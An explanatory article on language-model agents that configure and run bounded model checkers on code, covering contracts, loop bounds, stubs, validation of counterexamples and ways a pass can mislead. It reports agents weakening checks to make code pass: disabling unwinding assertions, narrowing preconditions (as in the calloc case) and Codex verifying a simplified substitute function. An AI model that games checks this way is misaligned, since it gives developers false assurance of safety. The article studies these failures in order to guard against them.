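# AI agents that run model checkers: how the loop works, who decides what, and how verification can falsely appear to succeed

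## Model checking and what an AI agent adds to it

Model checking determines whether a system obeys a stated rule by searching through what the system can do. A model checker is a program that takes a description of the system and a rule, then either finds a run that breaks the rule or reports that it found none. Some searches cover all possible runs, and others stop at a limit. *Model Checking*, the 2007 Turing Award lecture by Edmund Clarke, Allen Emerson and Joseph Sifakis, dates the field to 1981, when Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Sifakis in France independently published its founding papers. Engineers have since used model checkers on processor designs, operating-system code and cloud software.

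For most of that time, a specialist had to set up every run by hand, describing the system, stating the rule and choosing the limits, and then work out what the answer meant. Since 2025, AI agents built on language models have been taking over this work.

### A small system

Suppose two programs, A and B, share a printer, and a flag records whether the printer is busy. A program that wants to print first looks at the flag. If the flag is down, the program takes a second step, in which it raises the flag and starts printing, and when it has finished it lowers the flag again. At any moment, then, each program is idle, ready (it has seen the flag down) or printing, and the flag is up or down. One such combination is a state. A transition is a single step from one state to the next, such as A going from idle to ready. The starting state and the transitions together make up the model, a formal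 description of how a system behaves. (In this field the word does not mean a language model.)

A property is a statement about the system's behaviour that the checker can find true or false. "A and B never print at the same time" is an invariant, which means it must hold in every reachable state, or every state that some sequence of transitions leads to from the start. Invariants are safety properties, which rule out something bad, and a finite run is enough to violate one. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, such as a program that is ready to print eventually printing. Only an endless run can violate this property, because after any finite wait the program might still get its turn. In this example, B can print again and again while A stays ready for ever. The specification is the formal statement of what the system must do and under which assumptions, and it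 can exclude this run by including the assumption that A must sometimes get to move.

The invariant fails too. A checks the flag while it is down, and then B does the same. A raises the flag and prints. B has already checked the flag, so it also raises it and prints. These four steps are a counterexample, a concrete sequence of steps that violates the property. A programmer who reads it can see that checking the flag and raising it must be one indivisible step. With that change, the model has only three reachable states (neither printing, A printing, B printing), and the invariant holds in all of them.

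The original version has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 conceivable states, few enough to check on paper. Each additional program triples the number, so ten programs give 118,098 states and twenty give about seven billion. Adding a 32-bit integer to the model multiplies the count by about four billion. This growth is called the state explosion problem, and model checkers differ mainly in how they handle it.

### Three ways to search

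The most direct way to check a model is to visit its states one by one. TLC does this for TLA+, a language in which an engineer describes a system with one logical formula for the permitted starting states and another for the permitted steps. TLC begins with the starting states, works out every state that can follow, skips those it has already seen and tests the invariant on the rest, until it finds no new states. Lamport, Matthews and colleagues note in *Specifying and Verifying Systems With TLA+* that the error trace for a broken safety property is always as short as possible, which makes it easier to read.

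Specifications often allow any number of processors or messages, so the user also writes a configuration file that fixes a finite instance. These instances can be very small. For the part of the Alpha EV7 processor design that keeps its memory caches consistent, the largest instance TLC could feasibly check had one cache line, two data values and three processors. It had about 12 million reachable states, and checking it at first took several days. Lamport and colleagues had earlier found a bug in the previous generation's design by hand proof. The simplest form of that bug needed four processors, two memory locations and more than 15 messages, and they believed no exhaustive search could have reached it.

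Bounded model checking does not visit states one at a time. CBMC, the best-known tool of this kind for C programs, copies out the body of each loop a fixed number of times, which turns the program into a long one without loops, and then translates the result into a single formula. Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Kani*, write it in essence as

ψₖ = SSA(Pₖ) ∧ (¬φ₁ ∨ ¬φ₂ ∨ … ∨ ¬φₙ)

Here Pₖ is the program with its loops copied out to the bound k, SSA(Pₖ) is a set of equations that describes all of its executions, and each φ is a property to check. The formula is true exactly when some execution violates at least one property. A solver looks for values that make the formula true. If it finds some, they are the counterexample, including the input that triggers it. If there are none, no execution of Pₖ violates any of the properties. Kani, the subject of the paper, compiles Rust programs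 for the same engine.

Another way to handle state explosion is to make the model smaller. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) describes a method that starts with a coarse abstract model, which the tool derives from the program by leaving out detail. Suppose a program writes to a 16-byte buffer only while its index is below 15, and the abstraction omits the value of the index. In the abstract model, the write can land outside the buffer, so the checker returns a counterexample. The counterexample is spurious because the real program tests the index before writing. The tool then adds back whether the index is below 15 and checks the model again.

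An abstraction of this sort allows everything the real program can do and more. A pass therefore carries over to the real program, but a counterexample has to be checked against it because it may not be possible there. Bounded checking, by contrast, examines only runs up to a fixed length. Its counterexamples are executions of the program as encoded, but a pass doesn't rule out errors in longer runs.

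### A bounded verdict, worked through

Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023), in *The C Bounded Model Checker*, give a small login program that asks for a name and stores it in a 16-byte buffer. Its loop amounts to this:

```
until the user presses return:
    buffer[index] = next character
    index = index + 1
```

The buffer's positions are numbered 0 to 15 and the index starts at 0, so the seventeenth pass writes to position 16, one byte past the end. Attackers can exploit such writes to run their own code.

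With a bound of 20, CBMC finds the fault, and the trace shows an out-of-bounds write when the index reaches 16. With a bound of 8, the search stops at index 7. Every write it examines lands inside the buffer, so CBMC reports no array violation. This bounded verdict is correct for the stated number of loop iterations, but the program still writes outside the buffer in a later iteration.

CBMC can warn that a loop bound was too small. The CProver manual's *Understanding Loop Unwinding* page explains that CBMC can insert a check, called an unwinding assertion, after the last copy of the loop body. The assertion fails if the loop could still continue in some run. A loop of 100 passes needs a bound of 101, because the program evaluates the loop condition once more before it leaves the loop.

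On the login program, the unwinding assertion fails with a bound of 8. It also fails at 20 and would fail at 2,000, because the user can keep typing indefinitely. CBMC can find bugs in a loop like that but cannot show that there are none. Binary search in an array of 16 elements, by contrast, never needs more than five passes, because each pass at least halves the range. Kroening and colleagues show that every check, including the unwinding assertion, passes at a limit of 6. The array accesses are therefore safe in every run of that function.

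The CBMC version and flags determine whether a user gets the warning. According to Debian's *cbmc* manual page, CBMC adds unwinding assertions by default from version 6.0, and a flag turns them off. On an older version, if a user sets the bound to 8 and does not ask for these assertions, the array check passes without warning that the loop continues past that bound.

Even a bound that is known to be large enough may take too long to check. Delmas and colleagues took Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, which needs at most 93 passes on 64-bit numbers, and set the bound to 94. The run had not finished after an hour. They then gave Kani a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and that each pass preserves, so that the tool could reason about one arbitrary pass instead of 93. All 202 checks succeeded in 0.54 seconds. However, somebody had to find the invariant,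 and the solver could not prove that the result divides both inputs, so the verified contract states only that the result is positive.

### Deductive verifiers and proof assistants

Deductive verifiers such as Dafny, Verus (for Rust) and Frama-C (for C) reason this way, by induction instead of search. The programmer writes an invariant for each loop and a contract for each function. The contract consists of a precondition, which callers must ensure, and a postcondition, which the function guarantees on return. The tool turns these annotations into logical obligations and hands them to a solver. If the proof succeeds, it covers inputs of any size and loops of any length. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a failed attempt typically yields no concrete counterexample. This is a drawback when a language model writes the annotations, because the tool reports that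 an obligation was not proved but doesn't give the model an input that breaks the program.

In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), the user supplies the argument and the software checks that each step follows. This can establish almost anything that can be stated precisely, but writing the argument takes labour. According to *TLA+ Model Checking Made Symbolic* (2019), users of TLA+ would rather run the model checker TLC for days than write proofs in the language's own proof system. That preference dates from before language models could write proofs.

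Results from these tools apply only partly to model checking. An agent can misstate what a function should do whether it writes Dafny or runs CBMC, but problems with bounds arise only in bounded checking.

### What the checker cannot supply

A model checker automates the search, but everything that defines the search has to come from outside, beginning with the property. CBMC can generate some properties itself, such as "this array access stays in bounds", but none that cover what a particular program is meant to do, and it checks only those that someone has written or switched on. When Kroening and colleagues ran it on an absolute-value function with no assertions and no built-in checks enabled, the output ended in "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL" even though CBMC had checked nothing. With the overflow check on, CBMC found that the function fails for the most negative 32-bit integer, which has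 no positive counterpart.

The environment also comes from outside. Whether a function is safe can depend on what its callers pass in, so checks usually use a verification harness, a small program that sets up the inputs and assumptions, calls the code and states the properties. For the bounded check of Euclid's algorithm, Delmas and colleagues use a harness that lets both inputs take any value above zero, so the result does not apply to a call that passes zero. They say Kani's guarantees depend on a harness that adequately covers the inputs, correct contracts and sufficient bounds.

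Someone also has to decide what the model leaves out. An engineer wrote about 1,800 lines of TLA+ to describe the EV7 protocol, and Lamport and colleagues count about 70 errors in them, excluding simple slips. Most came from translating the informal design documents. TLC caught about 90% of these errors, while the whole effort found five errors in the design or implementation. Much of the work of model checking therefore went into getting the model right. A model that is too loose can also be hard to check. In a later project on Itanium systems, very abstract descriptions of some components allowed many more orderings of events than any real machine would, and TLC could not check large enough instances to give the team adequate confidence.

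These decisions also include the settings: the bound, the size of the instance, which checks to enable, which solver to use and how long to let it run. Changing a single number in these settings can affect whether a fault appears, as the login program shows.

### From fixed pipelines to agents

These jobs involve reading and writing, much of it formal text, and researchers began giving them to language models almost as soon as capable ones existed. The early systems, in 2023 and 2024, mostly followed a fixed loop of generating, checking and repairing. In a 2024 system by Jha and colleagues, a language model wrote C code, a formal model of that code and a mapping between the two. When compilation failed or the checker returned a counterexample, the system prompted the language model to correct the faulty piece and update the others to match. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs*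 (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 34 papers and found iterative or repair loops like this in twelve of them. Language models generally did well at syntax but poorly at meaning, often producing well-formed text that did not describe the right system.

Some pipelines had no repair step. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 translated each written plan into a model and a property in one pass, and the checker NuSMV then gave the verdict. About 7% of the outputs produced no usable verdict. Of the rest, 95.9% were right, though in several instances the model passed without fully capturing what the plan intended. GPT-5 did better, at 99.6%, when it judged the plans itself without the checker, so on easy material a translation step can lose more accuracy than the checker adds.

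In all these systems, a programmer had fixed the order of steps in advance. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, reading their output and choosing its next step. A tool call is structured text, generated by the language model, that specifies a program and its arguments. The surrounding software runs the program and adds the output to what the language model reads next. BMC-Agent, which Sun and colleagues built around CBMC and Kani, makes a new checking plan for each task. Specula, another such system, writes TLA+ models of existing code.

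Because the agent chooses the next step, it can expose a bug or hide it. Suppose it runs a current version of CBMC on the login program with a bound of 8 and gets a failed unwinding assertion. If it raises the bound to 20, CBMC finds the overflow. If it instead switches off the unwinding assertions, or adds an assumption that no name is longer than five characters, the next run reports success even though the overflow is still in the program.

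## How an agent runs a bounded model checker on program code

BMC-Agent never gives the checker a whole program. The formula for an operating-system kernel would be too large to solve, so Sun and colleagues designed the system to check one function at a time and to describe everything around that function with contracts. A language model proposes the contracts and the settings. Ordinary software turns them into a verification harness and runs CBMC or Kani. In outline, the algorithm is:

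```
parse the code and work out which function calls which
for each function, called functions before their callers:
    propose a contract
    choose the checks, the limits and the stubs
    build the harness and run the checker
    for each counterexample:
        test whether the real program could produce it
        if so, report a bug
        if not, revise the contract or settings and check again
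```

One of the paper's examples is a small function called read_u32, which reads four bytes from memory and returns them as a single number:

```
read_u32(p):
    return the 32-bit number stored in p[0], p[1], p[2], p[3]
```

The function read_u32 is safe only if p points to at least four readable bytes, and nothing in its code enforces that. Low-level code often relies on such assumptions, which are usually implicit in the callers or known only to a programmer. BMC-Agent has to recover this one before it can produce a useful result about read_u32.

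### Contracts between functions

To check a function alone, the harness must stand in for its callers, and something must stand in for the functions it calls. Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, give a minimal case, a function inc that adds one to a number. Its harness amounts to four lines:

```
x = any unsigned integer
assume x < 100
y = inc(x)
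assert y == x + 1
```

The first line leaves the value of x unspecified, so the checker covers all values at once. The second limits x to the values callers are supposed to pass. The same conditions can also form a contract on inc, with the precondition x < 100 and the postcondition that the result is x + 1.

According to CBMC's *Function Contracts*, an engineer first proves that the body of `inc` satisfies its contract. When the engineer later checks a function that calls `inc`, a stub can replace the call and return any value the contract's postcondition allows.

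Stubs keep each check small, but like the abstract models in the previous section, they can allow behaviors that the real code does not. According to *Function Contracts and Modular Verification*, in the documentation for another bounded model checker, ESBMC, a contract that is too weak can produce spurious counterexamples. If the postcondition of inc were only that the result is some unsigned integer, a caller that divides by inc(5) would appear to risk dividing by zero.

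People can do all of this by hand. For *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025), Amusuo, Patil and colleagues wrote 73 such setups for four embedded operating systems, taking an average of 87 minutes for each. They started with simple stand-ins, used the checker's error reports to find what was missing, and afterwards compared the assumptions they had added with the rest of the program. The checks took 61 seconds on average. The researchers put 89 known memory errors back into the code, and the checks exposed 66 of them, plus another 8 after the loop bounds were raised.

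BMC-Agent's loop is much the same. Harnesses are usually short, and the hard part is deciding what to put in them. Across 2,005 checking setups in 24 open-source projects, Kolyakov and colleagues found that the median harness had seven lines and one precondition.

### The first contract

BMC-Agent begins with a conventional parser, which finds the functions and builds the call graph, a map of which function calls which. The project's documentation, agentic-prover's *AProver*, describes two passes over the code, so that the graph includes calls between files. Calls through function pointers are harder to find. In VibeOS, a hobby operating system that is one of the test programs, applications reach the function kapi_file_size through a table of pointers, and the scan found no callers for it. BMC-Agent therefore treated it as an entry point, a function that outside code can call with any arguments.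 That was correct here, but it would have been wrong if the scan had missed callers that all check their arguments first.

The language model then reads the function's body and its callers and proposes a contract. For read_u32, the first precondition it proposes is that p is not null. This is a reasonable guess, since dereferencing a null pointer is the most familiar way for such a function to crash, but it doesn't specify how much memory p must point to.

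A postcondition lets the checker find mistakes that cause no crash. For example, the function align_up, in a C compiler that Claude wrote in Rust, rounds a number up to a multiple of another number, the alignment. When the result would be too large to represent, the function returns the original number without an error, so the built-in checks don't catch the mistake. The language model had written a postcondition that the result must be a multiple of the alignment. Kani found that this fails for the largest 64-bit integer and an alignment of 8, because dividing the result by 8 leaves a remainder of 7.

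The language model can also get the intended behaviour wrong. In the same compiler's code for 80-bit and 128-bit floating-point numbers, it got the arrangement of the bytes wrong, and the system produced four false alarms about correct functions. By default, BMC-Agent writes each contract twice and flags disagreements. This helps catch slips, but two drafts from the same language model can contain the same mistake.

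### Checks, limits and stubs

The next step is to configure the run. Some of CBMC's checks are off by default. Enabling them all everywhere makes the formulas larger and produces false alarms, because C programs sometimes let unsigned numbers wrap around on purpose. BMC-Agent's language model can choose checks for each function separately. For VibeOS's memory allocator calloc, which multiplies the number of items by the size of each, it turned on the check for unsigned overflow, because if the product wraps around to a small number, the buffer will be far too short. For read_u32, the important checks are those on memory access.

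By default, BMC-Agent runs Kani with a loop bound of 4 and a timeout of 120 seconds per function. If Kani reports that the bound was too small, BMC-Agent retries with a bound of 16. If Kani times out, BMC-Agent shortens the input arrays from at most four elements to at most two, and then to one. A pass on shorter arrays covers fewer inputs. For a Rust version of read_u32 that requires four readable bytes, an array limit of two would leave no permitted input.

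A single default bound is crude because loops differ in how many passes they need before anything can go wrong. *AutoSOUP* (Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues, 2026), a similar system for embedded C code, starts every loop at a bound of 1 and raises it where the loop affects a memory access. The language model uses facts such as the buffer size and the index step to estimate the smallest bound that could expose a violation. The right estimate would be 17 passes for the login program from the previous section, which has a 16-byte buffer. If the larger bound exceeds the time or memory budget, AutoSOUP reports it without applying it.

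The last choice is how to handle called functions. Including the real body of a called function gives the checker its exact behaviour but makes the formula larger. BMC-Agent includes some small functions that have no side effects and replaces others with stubs. read_u32 calls no other functions, so it needs no stubs. It has no loops either, so the bound excludes none of its executions.

Stubs can hide real bugs as well as cause false alarms. In an example from the AutoSOUP paper, process_record gets a record count from another function, then writes to positions 0 through that count in a ten-entry array supplied by its caller. If the stub for the other function returns only counts below 10, the writes stop at position 9 or earlier and the check passes. If the stub can also return 10, which takes a change of one character, the checker finds a write to position 10, one past the end of the array.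 To judge whether the pass can be trusted, a reviewer has to find out which counts the real function can return.

### Building the harness

BMC-Agent does not let the language model write the harness freely. The language model writes contracts in a small vocabulary, and a fixed program translates them into code for the checker. In the version that agentic-prover documents, `valid(p)` becomes the condition that p is not null, and `\result` stands for the return value. A harness for the first read_u32 contract would look roughly like this:

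```
n = any small length
p = pointer to a buffer of n bytes
assume p is not null
result = read_u32(p)
```

*HarnessLLM* (2026) takes the opposite approach for Rust and has a language model assemble the harness from existing test cases and repair it until it compiles. Compilation catches invented types and functions, but it can't show that the harness checks the right code. When Amusuo and colleagues asked the coding agent Codex to write complete setups for 57 functions, only 31.6% were structurally valid, against 93% for AutoSOUP in its narrower configuration. Codex often failed to get the real function to compile or finish, and wrote a simplified copy to verify instead. A fixed generator prevents this substitution by always calling the named function.

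Translation also has gaps, and one affects the property that read_u32 needs. In the vocabulary, `valid_range(p, 0, 4)` means that the four bytes starting at p are readable. According to the documentation, it is translated into the condition that p is not null, that 0 is at least 0 and that 4 is at least 0. A pointer to a single byte satisfies this condition. The length has to come from the buffer that the harness allocates, so if the generator allocates the wrong size, the model checker checks a different contract from the one that was written.

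The documentation also warns that clauses in ordinary English become comments, which the checker ignores. If the language model writes "p points to a complete record", that sentence appears in the harness but adds no assumption to the check. A strict mode forbids such clauses, and Sun and colleagues used it for their runs on established open-source libraries.

### Running the checker

With the first contract, the checker finds a counterexample for read_u32 almost immediately. The counterexample is a non-null pointer to a buffer that is too short, for instance one byte, so the read of p[1] is out of bounds. This input satisfies the precondition but still makes the function fail, so either the contract is too weak or the program has a bug, and the checker cannot determine which.

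BMC-Agent records every run as verified clean, counterexample or inconclusive. Verified clean means that the checker found no violation within the bound and under the contract, and Sun and colleagues store the result with those limits. A run is inconclusive if it times out or if the checker reports success without examining any conditions. The second condition covers the absolute-value function in the previous section, where CBMC printed a success message after checking nothing.

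One mistake in the code can cause many failures, so BMC-Agent first groups counterexamples by function and type of violated property, then passes one from each group to the next step. This saves a lot of work, but two separate out-of-bounds writes in the same function can end up in one group, and the second may not be found until someone fixes the first.

### Testing whether a counterexample is real

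Each remaining counterexample goes through up to four stages of validation, and each stage can be wrong in its own way.

In one stage, BMC-Agent replaces the stubs with the real bodies of the called functions, fixes the inputs to the values in the counterexample and runs the checker again. If the failure disappears, a stub had returned something that the real function never returns. If the failure remains, the function does fail on those inputs, within the bound. This stage does not check whether the program ever passes those inputs to the function. It changes nothing for read_u32, which had no stubs.

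Another stage traces the inputs up the call graph. At each step, BMC-Agent checks whether the caller can supply the values in the counterexample, continuing until it reaches an entry point or can't trace them further. Suppose the only caller of read_u32 is a file parser that first checks that at least four bytes remain. The parser can't pass a one-byte buffer, so the counterexample is spurious. If the parser skips that check, it may well pass one, and BMC-Agent has found a bug.

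A complete chain of calls can be impossible to execute even when each call is possible on its own. Suppose the program has a strict mode, fixed at startup. The main routine calls a decoder only when strict mode is on, and the decoder passes short buffers to read_u32 only when strict mode is off. If the checker tests each call separately and allows either mode, it will find both calls possible, even though no single run contains both. To rule out such chains, the checker would have to examine the whole chain as one program with one set of values, which is the large formula that the method was meant to avoid.

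Whether a finding counts as a bug also depends on which callers are considered. The C compiler mentioned above has its own read_u32, written in Rust, which reads from a byte array at a given position without checking the array's length. Sun and colleagues report that every existing call stays within bounds. Their "security" setting still counts the function as a real bug, because it is public and other code could pass it any position. Under their "safety" setting, the same finding is latent, meaning a weakness to fix before someone writes a careless call. They also argue that an attacker could reach such functions with a crafted object file, but if every existing call stays within bounds, a crafted file alone can't make the function crash.

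For the third kind of evidence, BMC-Agent runs the function without using the checker. It compiles a small C program that sets up the counterexample's values and calls the function, then checks whether it crashes. This catches mistakes in the formal encoding because the compiled code runs on a real processor. The absence of a crash is weak evidence, however. If read_u32 reads three bytes past the end of a small buffer, an ordinary compiled program will usually return whatever is there and continue. Some functions can't be tested this way. BMC-Agent could not build a standalone test for VibeOS's file lookup, which depends on global state.

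One case reported by Sun and colleagues suggests that a crash is not sufficient evidence of a defect, although they treat it as such. The counterexample called calloc with 2⁶³ items of size 0, so the product was 0 and nothing overflowed. The compiled test aborted because of an error in the test program, which went on to use the empty allocation as an array of 2⁶³ elements. The missing overflow check in calloc is still a real bug, which someone else had reported independently and which another run exposed with items of size 2.

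The last stage is an audit of whether the situation could arise in practice. Fixed rules first reject known kinds of false alarm, such as a library's global pointer being null when the library always sets it at startup. A language model then judges each remaining counterexample after reading it along with the contract, the harness and the surrounding code. If the model can't decide, BMC-Agent treats the counterexample as unrealistic. On VibeOS, the audit set aside 111 of 145 grouped reports, 26 of them because the language model was uncertain. Any real bug among those 111 would be missing from the final list.

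The audit can also rate a crash as realistic when normal use of the library can't cause it. For a function in the XML library libxml2, the compiled test crashed and the language model rated the finding realistic. The crash needed one pointer to be null while a related one was not. People who reviewed the code found that every place that clears the first pointer also clears the second, so only code that bypassed the library's interface could create that state. The project's documentation calls this audit a "noisy" layer of judgement, and it is off by default in the mode where language models act as investigating agents throughout.

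BMC-Agent labels each bug report with the strength of its evidence. The strongest evidence is a crash in the compiled test, the second strongest is a chain of calls traced to an entry point, and the third is a violation that the checker confirmed without a complete chain. Given the calloc case, readers should still check what the test program did before acting on a top-level report.

### Refining the contract

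Counterexamples that fail validation go back to the language model, which can refine the verification setup by changing the checker's settings, tightening the function's own precondition or strengthening the contract of a called function. A fixed guard rejects changes that could hide a real bug.

For read_u32, the refinement changes the precondition from requiring a non-null pointer to requiring four readable bytes. BMC-Agent rebuilds the harness with a four-byte buffer and runs the checker again. All four reads now fall inside the buffer, and the function is verified clean. Because the function has no loops or stubs, this result covers every call that meets the precondition.

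The refinement moves the risk to callers such as a parser, which must now guarantee four bytes at every call to read_u32 rather than only a non-null pointer. BMC-Agent checks the callers again after a contract changes. If one of them can't give the guarantee, the precondition should not have been tightened, and the original counterexample revealed a real bug. AutoSOUP explicitly checks proposed preconditions against callers. If a caller violates a precondition but the memory access is still safe, AutoSOUP's language model weakens the precondition, and if the access fails, AutoSOUP reports an error.

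Refinements made to satisfy the loop bound are more doubtful. VibeOS's calloc sets the new memory to zero one byte at a time, in a loop that can run for any number of passes. With a bound of 4, CBMC's first run failed an unwinding assertion. The language model classed this as an artefact of the bound and tightened the precondition to exclude the inputs that caused it, and the second run got past the loop. But a precondition strict enough to keep this loop within four passes rules out every allocation of more than a few bytes. Sun and colleagues present the refinement as a success because the second run led to the overflow. If that run had passed, however, it would have verified calloc for almost none of its uses, just as an assumption that nobody types more than five characters would "verify" the login program.

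By default, BMC-Agent runs at most five rounds of refinement for each function, then records whatever remains unresolved for later review. It keeps successful refinements for future runs, and it can turn a condition into a project-wide assumption once at least three functions have needed it independently. This is how it learned that libxml2's memory-allocation pointers are never null. Sharing assumptions saves the system from rediscovering the same false alarm in function after function, but a mistaken assumption would also spread across the project.

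### From functions to a program

If every function in a program has a contract and every check has passed, the results combine into a statement about the whole program. The entry point starts in a state that meets its precondition. Each time one function calls another, the caller has established the called function's precondition, so the called function returns with its postcondition true, and the caller continues from there. No function in the chain can commit a violation, because each has passed its own check under exactly these conditions. This argument depends on several assumptions.

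The checks must cover both what each function requires of its callers and what it guarantees them. If read_u32 requires four bytes, the stub that replaces it must test that every call provides them. A stub that only returns a valid-looking number would let a faulty caller pass. The real function must also pass its own check. If that check is inconclusive, every function that calls read_u32, directly or indirectly, relies on an unverified guarantee.

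A stub also has to allow everything the real function can do, including writing to memory through pointers and changing global variables. This is why the example contract in CBMC's documentation has a write set, which lists the memory that the function may change. If a parsing function advances the current position but its stub doesn't, the model checker checks the caller in a program that behaves differently from the real one.

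A function's contract has to state what the function and its callers need from each other. VibeOS uses a font library that stores a buffer together with its size, which it takes from the font file. The function that reads a byte compares the current position with the stored size, so it can read past the end of the buffer if a damaged font gives a size of one gigabyte for a much smaller buffer. BMC-Agent's language model wrote the precondition that the stored size must match the real allocation, and CBMC's counterexample then showed a read far outside the buffer. If the contract had left out this relation, each function could have looked correct when checked alone. *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (Amusuo et al.) describes the general problem that checking units separately can miss defects in which one unit makes a pointer invalid and another uses it.

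Each function's loop bounds also limit the combined result. If one function passed with its loops fully covered and another passed with its loops checked only up to four iterations, the combined result holds only for runs in which the second function's loops stay within four iterations. All the checks must also use the same version of each contract. After BMC-Agent refines a function's contract, earlier results for that function's callers still rely on the old version, so BMC-Agent must check those callers again.

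Recursion makes it impossible to process every callee before its caller, because two functions that call each other each need the other's contract first. For the violations discussed here, one can in principle assume both contracts and argue by induction on the length of the call chain. This argument doesn't show that the recursion ends.

Finally, the argument follows one function at a time and assumes that nothing else changes memory in the meantime. Amusuo and colleagues exclude programs with memory shared between threads from AutoSOUP for this reason. In an operating-system kernel, an interrupt can run other code between any two instructions. If an interrupt handler frees a buffer after the parser has counted its four bytes but before read_u32 reads them, the read fails, even though both functions can meet their contracts when each is checked separately.

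## What the agent may decide and what the checker decides

Sun and colleagues sum up the division of labour between BMC-Agent's language model and its checker as "agents propose, solvers verify". Language models make mistakes that are hard to predict, whereas a solver's answer follows from its formula. If a bad proposal could waste time but never cause a faulty program to be verified, nobody would need to trust the language model.

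That hope depends on more than the search. A reported pass tells a reader something about the real program only if four premises hold:

1. The checker answers its query correctly.
2. The query expresses the question that somebody meant to ask.
3. No revision after a failed check removes anything the real program can do.
4. The result that reaches the reader is the checker's own.

If all four are true, the intended property holds for the real program up to the bound. A checker can't establish them by itself, because its only input is the current query, which doesn't include anyone's intentions, earlier versions of the query or the report that follows. It can help most with revisions, because some doubts about a revision can be written as further queries.

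In a BMC-Agent run, the decisions fall out like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The language model writes the postcondition and selects built-in checks | A parser tests the syntax, and a second draft may reveal a disagreement |
| Assumptions | The language model writes the precondition | The parser, and later checks of the callers |
| Bound | A default, which a refinement can change | Unwinding assertions, if they are on |
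| Abstraction | The language model writes the contracts behind the stubs | A check of each real function against its contract |
| Verdict | CBMC or Kani | For a counterexample, reruns and a compiled test; for a pass, nothing further |
| Triage of counterexamples | Fixed rules and the checker, then the language model | People who review the findings |
| Revision | The language model | A fixed guard, then a new run |
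| Report | Ordinary software, from the recorded outcome | A rerun of the same harness |

Only the verdict belongs entirely to the checker. The table also shows that a counterexample goes through several stages of validation, but Sun and colleagues let a clean result skip them all. A faulty contract that makes a function pass therefore gets very little scrutiny compared with one that makes it fail.

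### Whether the checker's answer is right

Model checkers have bugs too. When Sun and colleagues compared tools on benchmark programs with known answers, one standalone verifier reported that a faulty program was safe. Running a wrong counterexample usually exposes the error, but a wrong pass provides no input to run, so the natural test is to give the same query to a different checker.

Shanmuganathan, Richter and Wehrheim (2026), in *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering*, tried this with harnesses that an agent had built for CBMC. They took three old bugs from the C projects curl and libuv and ran each harness with three other tools. All four tools found the libuv bug. On the repaired code, CBMC and one other tool established safety, while the remaining two reached no conclusion. The curl harnesses worked less well with the other tools. Two had trouble with C features they didn't support,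 and the third found both bugs only after the researchers had added missing definitions by hand.

Agreement between checkers is good evidence that they searched the harness correctly, but it doesn't show what the harness left out. If an assumption excludes the only input that fails, all four tools will correctly report a pass. That the checker is correct is still probably the safest of the four premises, because thousands of runs exercise the same checker and someone is likely to notice its errors, whereas each contract that an agent writes is new.

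### Whether the query asks the intended question

If the contract for read_u32 requires only that the function return some 32-bit number, a version that puts the four bytes in the wrong order would pass, and the checker would have made no mistake. Sun and colleagues call such overly weak specifications their system's primary failure mode, which the system can't detect by itself. A contract that is too permissive everywhere "produces no counterexample at all and leaves no trace".

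People write bad queries too. Kolyakov and colleagues found specification errors in 35 harnesses across ten open-source projects. In one group of 21 affected harnesses, every check still succeeded. One faulty condition was always true on ordinary x86-64 processors, so it excluded every input from a proof that the code doesn't panic.

An agent adds another difficulty, because the language model being tested may also write the test. *Grading the Graders* (2026) catalogues failures in systems that verify language models' reasoning, and traces every one to the source of the condition being checked and none to the judge that applied it. In one case, the verifier got all 42 unit cases right, but the language model it was checking gave it the wrong subproblems. The paper makes the same point about proofs in Lean, where the software checks each proof but a language model wrote the statement being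 proved.

Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, measured how far a formal check can get when a language model supplies its input. They asked an agent questions about code, and a language model then translated the agent's answer into simple logical facts, such as "the value of a at line 1 reaches line 3". A logic engine tested whether those facts supported the conclusion. For an explanation to be correct, two implications must hold:

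actual behaviour of the code ⇒ the agent's claims

the agent's claims ⇒ the condition to verify

The engine tested only the second. Sistla and colleagues left the first for later work, so the engine would accept a false claim about the code as true.

In the main test, the agent judged whether the two code fragments in each of 20 pairs were equivalent. It was wrong on eight pairs. The verifier caught six of those errors and missed two. Of the agent's twelve correct answers, the verifier confirmed nine and wrongly rejected three.

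In all six of the errors the verifier caught, the agent had called two different programs equivalent. One pair differed in a single condition, which called has_value in one version and IsEmpty in the other. The agent wrongly inferred from the names that these functions were logical opposites. The verifier treats functions with different names as different, so it rejected the equivalence. The same strictness explains some of its mistakes. For example, it rejected a correct answer that a switch statement was equivalent to a chain of if-else tests, because its vocabulary was too coarse to show this.

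In the two errors the verifier missed, by contrast, the agent concluded that equivalent programs were different because it hadn't fetched the code that would have shown they were equivalent. The verifier had the same incomplete facts, so it accepted the conclusion. Neither miss would have let a harmful change through, but both show that the verifier can't make up for facts the agent doesn't supply. The sample is also small and partly favours the method, since Sistla and colleagues chose 15 of the 20 program pairs so that their vocabulary could describe them fully. All six errors the verifier caught came from those 15.

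In the same study's second task, the agent explained 20 memory errors five times each. People judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The verifier confirmed only 18 of these with one round of translation and 36 with five. It missed the rest mostly because the language model kept leaving out facts that its own explanation contained. The verifier confirmed none of the invalid explanations.

Another safeguard is to prevent the agent from choosing the property to check. Shanmuganathan and colleagues check only assertions that developers have already written into the code, and their agent builds the harness around them. This stops the agent from writing a weak property, but it limits the check to what developers thought to assert. The agent can still weaken the check through the harness, by narrowing the inputs or writing stubs that allow too few behaviors.

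### Whether revisions keep the real behaviour

A spurious counterexample requires a change to the query, and the quickest change is to add an assumption that excludes the input that produced it. Sun and colleagues therefore accept a refinement only if it is effective, satisfiable, non-deleting and justified. For a tightened precondition, these conditions mean roughly the following:

- Effective: the new precondition rules out the counterexample.
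- Satisfiable: at least one input still meets the new precondition.
- Non-deleting: the new precondition keeps every call that the real program can make.
- Justified: something in the program supports the change, such as a test that every caller performs first.

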